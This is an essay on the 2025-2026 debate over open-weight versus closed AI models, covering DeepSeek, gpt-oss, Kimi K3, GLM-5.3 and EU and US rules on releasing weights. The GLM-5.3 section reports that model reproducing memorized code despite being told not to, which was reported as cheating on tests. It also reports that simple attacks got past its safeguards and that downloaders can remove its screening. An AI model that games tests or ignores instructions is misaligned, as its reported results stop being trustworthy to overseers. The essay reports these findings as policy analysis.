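On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The first reports said it matched OpenAI's recent models for a fraction of the cost and hardware. Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that convinced many Americans they were losing the space race. The Columbia Journalism Review observed that much of the coverage and the Trump administration took the same view. Newspaper coverage of open models also peaked in this period.

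Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that DeepSeek's success showed open-source models surpassing proprietary ones, and that people who saw it as China surpassing the United States were misreading it. He pointed out that DeepSeek had built on published research and free software, including Meta's. LeCun had an interest in this reading, since it made DeepSeek's success an argument for Meta's strategy.

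His argument had helped an American company in January. By February it was also useful to Chinese officials, and his sentence, or one very like it, had appeared in the Chinese state press. *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor* (Zhou, 2025), a China Daily column, credited a Chinese economist with the view that the success was about "open-source models surpassing closed systems" and not about China surpassing America. The column compared this openness to China's visa-free travel policies. But it also said that attempts to contain China would be futile because its rise was "unstoppable", so it still framed the success partly as a national contest.

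Neither slogan was accurate about which models were best. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary by Huw Roberts for the British defense institute RUSI, found few meaningful parallels with Sputnik and little evidence that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI. LeCun would have been right to say that open models were "catching up with" closed ones, but the British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the models best at hacking in its tests since 2023 have always been closed.

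He was right, however, that the Soviet Union did not give the United States the plans for its rocket. But DeepSeek published its weights and described its methods, so American companies with more computing power could copy whatever worked, as Roberts also pointed out.

#### The $5.6 million figure

The number that frightened investors was $5.6 million, which many people took to be the cost of building R1. DeepSeek had published it in December 2024, almost a month before R1 came out, in its technical report on an earlier model called V3. The calculation multiplied the computing time of the final training run by an assumed rental price:

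2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5.576 million

The report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek was therefore honest about what the figure measured, but it covered only one successful attempt and not the cost of building the company's ability to make it. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again for computing alone.

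Roberts gave the right explanation, but also compared DeepSeek's cost with an estimated $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4o. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index gives that estimate for GPT-4, an older model. If the AI Index is right, DeepSeek looked cheaper than its current competitors partly because it was being compared with a model from 2023. V3 was still impressively cheap, but its reported training cost had already been public for a month when American technology shares fell over it, losing $1 trillion in one day by Roberts's account.

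Many commentators also concluded that American controls on chip exports had failed. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia H800 chips bought before the controls began to cover them in October 2023, so its success was weak evidence of whether the controls worked.

#### Why Americans told the story

Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the magazine Rest of World, told CJR that American voices dominate because the head of a successful American company will be on television the next day, while the head of a Chinese company tries to avoid attention, which can bring political trouble. Foreign outlets also struggle to get journalists' visas, and Chinese citizens usually aren't allowed to work for them inside China, so most reporters, including Zhou, follow the industry online and by phone from abroad.

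Zhou read posts by DeepSeek's researchers and found them discussing technical problems with American colleagues. The researchers seemed proud of a scientific result and eager to share it. Their posts are better evidence of their motives than Andreessen's comparison, but a few employees' public posts can't establish what the company or the Chinese government wanted.

### gpt-oss: openness as an American value

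On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, two models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under a standard open-source license. They were OpenAI's first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. OpenAI did not release the training data. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing the weights.

Sam Altman described the release as an open set of AI tools "created in the United States, based on democratic values". OpenAI said in its announcement that American open-weight models would help expand "democratic AI rails", by which it seems to have meant systems from democratic countries that others would build on. Two weeks earlier, the White House had called for leading open models founded on American values. OpenAI had previously justified openness by its benefits to humanity and caution by the danger of misuse, but it now presented the free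 release as a contribution to a contest between political systems.

"Democratic" here can refer to where a model's developer is based, how the model answers, or who makes decisions about it. The word was accurate in the first sense but not in the third, since OpenAI made every decision itself. The second sense is the most interesting because researchers can test it. A model trained under Chinese censorship may avoid questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre that an American model answers. But a model's origin matters less once its weights are published, because others can retrain it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. Similar retraining could presumably make an American model censor its answers.

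The hope that the world would build on American open models has not fared well. By November 2025, Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) reported that Chinese models were quickly gaining users around the world, and connected this with fears of a bubble in expensive American AI. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models. In August 2026, a year after gpt-oss, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly or run a model on their own machines. Its customers are not typical, but they are the developers whom a free American model should have attracted.

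### Kimi K3: countries or release models

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by July 27, so much of the alarm about this "open" model came before anyone could download it. Lambert's timeline lists K3 among the July releases, so the company seems to have kept its promise.

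The first claims about quality also came from Moonshot, whose own tests generally placed K3 above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but below Claude Fable 5. K3 also scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. The results showed that a very good model would soon be available to anybody with enough hardware, but not that China had overtaken America.

Dean Ball of OpenAI granted that K3 seemed very good but called a world dominated by open weights a potential "dystopian hellscape", Scientific American reported. The administration considered restrictions while the industry organized its open letter. Others in Washington thought fear was the real problem. R Street's *Model Panic* argued that treating openness as suspicious merely sends users to Chinese models. It said developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi wouldn't wait for American officials to settle their rules, or rely on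 a technology those officials could turn off.

On August 4, *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) argued that the real race is between open and closed models instead of between the U.S. and China. It said American chip controls had forced Chinese companies to find more efficient methods and to publish weights so that foreign cloud companies would supply the computing power. As evidence, it cited the price of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which was one point behind GPT-5.6 Luna on an independent index of AI performance but cost 60% less per task, even after OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80%.

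Their case is good on price but weaker on the race between open and closed models. Moonshot did not treat Luna as the model to beat, so the comparison shows that open models had become excellent value, not that they had caught up with the best. Nearly all of the open models they discuss are also Chinese and nearly all of the closed ones American, so the evidence can't separate that race from the older one between China and America. Meta's open models and the first model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, published two days before K3 appeared, would have been better examples for them. They also claim that China turned to openness to adapt to scarce chips, not as a grand strategy. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the chip controls made open weights more attractive but don't fully explain the choice, and Chinese leaders have since embraced the result.

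Shao and Graylin did correct the common belief that a Chinese model will send its users' data to China. This is a sensible worry about a Chinese company's app, but when an American company runs the weights on American servers, the data can stay there. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, is more worried because nobody outside Moonshot can fully examine how it made the model. The danger would be greatest for an agent with internet access, and an operator can reduce it by limiting that access.

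### GLM-5.3: a warning and a missing attack

The next dispute was about hacking. On August 14, 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write programs that use such flaws to break in, only those two scored higher among the models Z.ai tested.

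But before publishing the weights, Z.ai let selected security partners use the model, much as Anthropic had done in Project Glasswing. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as saying he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release before. After a two-week delay, anyone could download the 320-billion-parameter model under a very permissive license. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, judged that the episode "lent both sides credibility".

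Anthropic made the case against the release on September 29. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledged that it can help defenders too. In the test of writing break-in programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives these figures.

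Z.ai had said it added several layers of protection, including systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because people who download the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring.

Anthropic sells a competing product, and its researchers were in effect comparing a rival's safeguards with their own, which is a reason to look at other tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an assessment on September 17. Fasano and colleagues cite it as finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks with many dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight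 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

In a separate test, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. About 80% of the successful runs it reviewed used code the model had memorized, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to. High scores may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the original program, which would help less with software the model has never seen. Irregular had already seen closed models use memorized code in the same way.

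The replies to Anthropic focused on consequences. Nathan Lambert wrote on October 6 that, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

Lambert's observation is weak evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. A month is a short time, a hacker who runs a model on a private machine leaves no record with any developer, and victims rarely learn what software the attacker used. On the other side, Anthropic measured what the model can do and how easily people can make it do so, which is different from measuring harm. To estimate the marginal risk, researchers would have to know what the same attackers could already do with older open models. R Street mentions that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how to strip the safety controls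 from GLM-5.2, the previous version, so they had an open model to work with before August.

MIT Technology Review covered the dispute on October 13 in an article that again set Jensen Huang against Dario Amodei. The summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) suggests that the article was fairer than many. It included Elizabeth Seger's argument that open models prevent a mass concentration of power, the finding that people can easily retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests, and some options between the two positions. Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data or release a model in stages, as OpenAI tried with GPT-2. They could also make a model resist tampering, although no current method survives every attack.

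Other outlets kept to older narratives. Irregular's report led to Pogorelec's headline about an "open-weight" model that cheated, while AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) put the model's nationality first. Both headlines are true, but they would give readers different ideas of whether the news was about a kind of release or a country. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* combined the two subjects, with a headline about safety and a summary line about China closing the gap with the United States.

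### How far behind open models are

Most of these stories depend on how close open models are to the best closed ones. Evaluators usually express this gap as the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches its results.

In July 2026, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. It also used simulated company networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI used its own tests, which covered more than hacking.

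| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |

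For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so open models were catching up. They were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to tune them for the tests.

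GLM-5.3 is too new for that comparison. Anthropic's figures put it close to a model announced less than five months earlier. Irregular's figures suggest a longer gap, since the company first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. On general ability, MIT Technology Review found in October that the top eight models on a leading independent ranking were all closed and that open ones trailed by a few months. Together, these findings suggest that open models were four to eight months behind in the second half of 2026.

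A gap measured in months can mislead because it doesn't show how much better the newest closed models are, and a few months matter more when progress is fast. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, and it warned that it could not predict from its July results whether open models would repeat those jumps. The gap also depends on when companies choose to release their models. If closed developers hold back their strongest models, the measured gap shrinks even though open models have not improved.

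### One release, several conclusions

Writers in 2026 drew very different lessons from a Chinese company publishing the weights of a strong model, and each lesson depended on a further assumption.

*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's strategy of having the best models may be losing to a cheaper, open alternative. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in December, presents open weights as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, although many of the best open-weight models come from an authoritarian country. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would do little to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

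| Conclusion | What it also assumes |
|---|---|
| The United States should encourage its own open models (R Street) | Users will choose Chinese models if American ones are unavailable or unreliable |
| American leadership is at risk (Williams) | Wide use brings a country influence even if its models are not the best |
| Malicious hackers have gained a lot (Fasano and colleagues) | They could not do nearly as well with what they had |
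| Restrictions on American developers are futile (Stoica) | Chinese developers will keep publishing strong models |
| The two countries should cooperate (Shao and Graylin) | Each gains more from shared civilian AI than from a lead |
| Open weights help dissidents | Dissidents can obtain and run the models without being caught |

Some of these conclusions are compatible. A release can help both hackers and dissidents, and restrictions can be futile even when the danger is real. The disagreement is over the assumptions, most of which are questions of fact. Shao and Graylin hope that civilian AI will become a "global public good", which is close to what Ball feared when he wrote of AI communism, so they and Ball disagree largely about values and about who would pay for the next model.

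Jaipragas (2026) wrote in *Open or closed AI?*, a column in Singapore's Straits Times, that a Singaporean should be able to defend either side with conviction. He thought the two sides roughly matched the two superpowers, but both countries had recently indicated that they would cut the rest of the world off from their best models if it suited them. He advised smaller states not to pick a side early.

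## How the open-or-closed distinction entered law and policy

A newspaper that calls a restricted model open source misleads its readers, but once a law uses the term, a company can also gain or lose money depending on whether its model qualifies. The European Union and the United States both drew legal lines between open and closed models from 2023 to 2025, though in different places and for different purposes.

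### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which include the language models behind chatbots. Since August 2, 2025, anyone who puts a new one on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

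Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write the documentation, inform other companies or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the reasons. Lawmakers thought open models help research and economic growth, and that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model has already been transparent. But publication "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data, so the duties concerning data still apply.

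To qualify, a developer must publish those items under a license that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The list does not include training data or training code. A model can therefore be open source under European law but only open-weight under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

The European Commission is much stricter about licenses. Its guidelines reject licenses that limit use to noncommercial purposes, ban redistribution, require an extra license for services above a certain number of users, or require separate commercial licenses for particular uses. The clause about 700 million monthly users in Meta's Llama license matches the third restriction almost exactly, though the guidelines don't mention Meta. The license of Muse Spark Open would probably fail too, because the Commission treats a model as paid if use is free only up to a certain scale. DeepSeek-R1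 and gpt-oss avoid this problem because they have standard open-source licenses.

Developers may still check users' identities for security, provided they don't discriminate, for instance by country. They may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate. This is hard to reconcile with another passage, which allows no restrictions on use except those about attribution and sharing on the same terms. A developer that bans a few uses can't be sure which passage would apply. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it differently.

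The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means that they are among the most capable and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider can contest the presumption, but the Commission won't accept the model's safeguards as an argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not they publish the weights.

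Under the guidelines, the Commission can impose fines from August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

### "Widely available" weights and marginal risk

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, referred to powerful models with "widely available" weights, a more exact phrase than "open source". The order gave posting on the internet as an example but did not define the phrase further, so it was unclear whether weights that a company shared with a few hundred approved researchers would count. It acknowledged both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards, and directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report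 back. A separate part required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether open or closed. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By then the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, had published its report on July 30, 2024. It judged open weights by their marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models and other technology:

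marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

In a 2024 paper, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for estimating how much risk open models add. An analyst identifies a specific threat, then establishes how large the risk is without open models and how well existing defenses handle it. The analyst next examines the evidence that open models increase the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The added risk from fraudulent email will often be small, because fraudsters can already write the emails themselves or use other models. A model that gives a novice reliable help with making a virus could add far more risk, since few novices can get such help elsewhere.

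In 2024, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future ones. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and act if the risks grew.

This is a sensible way to avoid blaming open models for crimes that people would have committed anyway, but the result depends heavily on what each model is compared with. Suppose ten models are released one after another, and each raises the risk by 5% over the one before. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor might approve them all, even though together they raise the risk by 63%. A supporter of release can fairly answer that part of the increase would have happened through closed models, but that argument requires someone to estimate the total increase as well as each step. The agency's advice to keep monitoring would help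 only if officials measured both.

### The 2025 export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before Biden left office. The framework made the distinction part of a binding rule by requiring a license to send a closed model's weights abroad if the developer had used 10^26 or more operations to train it.

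The bureau reasoned that the weights are the hardest part of a model for a hostile government to reproduce, because training them takes thousands of advanced chips. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards, and a single theft is enough for copies to spread anywhere. Officials would therefore normally refuse a license unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 other places, including Japan, Taiwan and much of Western Europe.

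Anyone could publish weights without a license. The bureau gave these reasons:

- It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.
- It judged that "for now" the benefits outweighed the risks. Small groups could use open models to study safety or build products such as translation apps.
- Its general practice was not to require licenses for exporting open-weight models.

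The bureau also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there was little reason to steal a model when a better one was free. The exemption applied the idea of marginal risk to closed models, and the control would loosen automatically whenever somebody published a stronger open model.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open-source development outside the controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the rule but wanted the government to extend export controls to open models. Its president, Brad Carson, compared advanced AI to missile blueprints.

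### One model under both laws

Suppose an American company trains a model with 2×10^26 operations. The bureau's technical notes explain how to count them in a simple model. For each piece of training data, a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations to produce an output and 4*N* to work out how to correct the weights. Training on *D* pieces therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. A model with a trillion weights would reach 2×10^26 after about 33 trillion pieces:

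6 × 10^12 × 3.3×10^13 ≈ 2×10^26

That is 20 times the European threshold and twice the American one.

| Question | If the company publishes the weights | If it keeps them private |
|---|---|---|
| Does the EU's open-source exemption apply? | No, because the Act presumes systemic risk | No |
| Must the company test the model and reduce its risks under the EU Act? | Yes | Yes |
| Under the US rule, does it need a license to give the weights to a Brazilian company? | No | Yes, and officials would normally refuse |
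| Under the US rule, does it need a license to let that company use the model online? | No | No |

In Europe the company has the same duties whether or not it publishes the model, although some would be harder to fulfill after publishing. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but the company could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The open-source exemption would matter only for a smaller model. If the model were trained with 5×10^24 operations, for instance, publishing it under a qualifying license would usually spare the company the documentation.

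Under the American rule, the company would need a license to send the closed weights to a single Brazilian firm, but it could publish them worldwide without one. Publishing would also loosen the control for its rivals, because their closed models would need no license if they took less computing to train than a model as capable as the published one would. The company could also train its published model further, keep the new version closed, and export it without a license, as long as the extra training took less than about 5×10^25 operations.

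The rule also treated cautious release worse than full release. Published weights needed no license, but weights shared only with chosen partners did not count as published. A company that wanted foreign security researchers to examine its weights for a month before publication might therefore have needed a license to share them.

### From rescission to the AI Action Plan

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to start complying with most of the rule, but the Trump administration announced days earlier that it would rescind it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* explains that officials had orders not to enforce the rule, but that the text of the regulations was still unchanged. The common statement that the government rescinded the rule that month is therefore imprecise. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* adds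 that the bureau had not specifically addressed the controls on weights. After a later ruling by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, the law firm Pillsbury still treated the rule as formally in effect and warned exporters of a possible risk.

In practice the administration has abandoned the rule, and its newer controls apply to chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes an interim rule from November that restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under an arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries.

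The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Under the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", the plan argued that start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, and that businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send elsewhere. It added that open models could become worldwide standards and so had strategic value. The plan let developers decide whether to release a model, but called on the government to support open models, mainly by giving researchers and start-ups better access to computing power.

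The plan set policy but imposed no legal duties, so companies did not need a definition of "open". It used both "open-source" and "open-weight" without distinguishing them. Its results have disappointed some in Congress. In November 2026, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States still had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

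### The order against Anthropic

The American government's most drastic action against particular AI models concerned closed ones. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without creating a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Next Web reported that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not practically check users' nationality on a shared cloud service.

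The 2025 rule had left people free to use closed models through apps and paid interfaces. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter stretched laws about transferring technology to cover using it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. The weights never leave the data center, which suggests that it hasn't, but someone who can ask a model to find security flaws gets much of its value without them.

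The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time, but Bloomberg soon did. The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

Both sides of the debate about openness can cite this episode. Officials were able to get the models withdrawn within a day because Anthropic had kept the weights, a form of control that critics of open release want to preserve. But customers who had done nothing wrong also lost access. About 100 security experts protested that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. The Chinese developer Zhipu launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as proof that nobody could rely on American models.

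### Proposals about Chinese models

Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models distinguish models by country of origin as well as by type of release. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases. It also says that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions another option, requiring American companies to guarantee the security of the Chinese models they use and accept liability for breaches.

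The Commerce Department had already put one open-weight developer, Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. Zhou found that by mid-October 2026 it had not listed any company in response to the accusations of distillation. In November, Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) described a milder idea, which was to require companies that use a Chinese model to say so on their websites. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. According to Reuters, it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support.

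A disclosure rule would be cheap and would leave the choice to companies, but it could mislead customers who assume that every Chinese model sends their data to China. A useful notice would also include where the model runs and who can see the data.

In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to pay to remove it. The comparison is a fair warning about how quickly companies can come to depend on a cheap product. It is less convincing about a maker's control over its product, since a downloaded model keeps working without its maker and a company can often replace it with another. The committee's finding that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss is a stronger argument, because that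 danger would remain even if the model ran on an American server.

### Rules for open and closed models alike

Some rules don't depend on how a developer releases a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish information about a new model when they release it, whether they publish its weights or offer access through an interface. The largest companies must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The tests that Amodei proposed in July 2026 would go further, because they would be mandatory before release. They remain a proposal, and the White House's August framework is voluntary.

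China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict deploying some models abroad, but would not stop foreigners from using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licenses for open-source exports. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

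Like the American rule of 2025, the draft does not restrict online access and exempts published technology. But the offer of simplified licenses suggests that a Chinese developer might need permission before first publishing a restricted model, which an American developer would not have needed. If the final list works that way, the Chinese government will be able to stop the releases that its officials now praise.

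### What a line at publication gets right and wrong

A rule that sorts models by whether they have been published is easy to apply. An official can usually establish in minutes whether anyone can download a file, while experts may argue for months about whether a model gives dangerous help with biology. Publication also makes a real difference, because no one can undo it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

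The fact that nobody can recall a released model is a reason to require more care before publication rather than to exempt it. The American rule was strictest about closed weights, whose owners could still protect them, and placed no restrictions on publishing weights, which no one could reverse. The bureau's best defense was that open models were weaker at the time, but that could change within months, which is why the bureau wrote "for now".

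Nobel and colleagues argue that treating models as either "open" or "closed" is a mistake with practical consequences, because a developer can open each part of a model to a different degree. They want policymakers to decide which parts should be open for each goal. The European exemption already does this in part, since it excuses open developers from some documentation but still requires them to summarize training content. A complete scheme would be more accurate, but small developers might need a lawyer to find out which duties applied to them.

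Thresholds based on training compute don't measure capability well either. The Bureau of Industry and Security called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, shows how the proxy can fail. It uses about 37 billion of its weights for each piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces:

6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 ≈ 3.3×10^24

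That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one, yet the model's successor alarmed policymakers in Washington. The Commission could still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but the presumption would not apply. A better rule might use compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what their developers must do. It would still need a way to catch efficient models that fall below the threshold.

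### Whose language the rules use

Many of these rules contain arguments that advocates of open models also make, but that alone doesn't show that advocates influenced them. The link is easiest to document in the 2025 export rule. The bureau cited the telecommunications agency's report by name and repeated its commitment to monitor the risks of open models. That report drew on public comments and on work by Kapoor and colleagues, who included people from Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. Researchers who favored openness therefore helped supply the concept of marginal risk, but the concept would also justify restrictions if the added risk turned out to be large.

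David Sacks, who later accused closed laboratories of wanting to eliminate open-source competition, was one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan. He therefore probably agreed with its passage on open models, though his signature doesn't show who wrote it. The plan's claim about strategic value resembles the argument that Nick Clegg of Meta made in November 2024. But many other people were making the same argument by July 2025, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Meta's wording influenced the plan.

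The preamble of the EU's AI Act credits open models with contributing to "research and innovation". GitHub, Hugging Face and several open-source groups had made a similar case to lawmakers in July 2023, before the EU agreed on the final text. Given that timing, they could have influenced the preamble, but lawmakers could also have reached the same view on their own. Researchers would need drafts, meeting records or testimony from the negotiators to determine which happened.

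Part of the American exemption came from older export regulations rather than the debate about AI. Those regulations already excluded published technology, and the bureau cited that exclusion when it exempted open weights. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, also includes a clause protecting "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The older exclusion applies equally to a textbook and a trillion-parameter model, although only the model can carry out a task for the person who downloads it.

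## What is actually released: degrees of openness measured

Checking whether a model's weights are online is easy, but finding out what else the developer published takes much longer, because someone has to look for the training data, read the license and judge whether the documentation is useful to an outsider. Researchers have done this for more than a hundred models and found that developers who call their models open vary widely in what they publish. They also found that some closed developers tell the public more about their work than some who release their weights.

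### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged AI systems on a six-level scale. Irene Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, but the scale includes the risks of openness as well as the benefits.

| Level | Example at launch | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's image generator Imagen | Look at the results that the developer chooses to show |
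| Staged | GPT-2 | Study smaller versions while they wait for the largest |
| Hosted | Midjourney, an image generator | Type requests and see the results |
| Programming interface | GPT-3 | Connect their own programs to the model and sometimes fine-tune it |
| Downloadable | Meta's language model OPT-175B | Run the model privately, study its weights, change it and disable its safeguards |
| Fully open | BLOOM | Also examine the training data and code |

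A company that keeps an image generator fully closed might show the public only pictures of animals, so outsiders can't see how the model depicts different groups of people. If the company offers a programming interface, outsiders can sometimes find out things it hasn't disclosed. For example, researchers used a testing program from EleutherAI, a decentralized research group, to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The company can still monitor its users and cut off their access.

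Developers can also limit a model to approved users. Solaiman warned in February 2023 that this is unreliable for downloadable models, because an approved user can pass the file on. LLaMA leaked in much the same way a few weeks later. Staged release can fail for the same reason. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

In Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly near the open end of the scale, while large companies tended to keep more powerful ones closed. That pattern no longer holds, as Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and anyone can download it.

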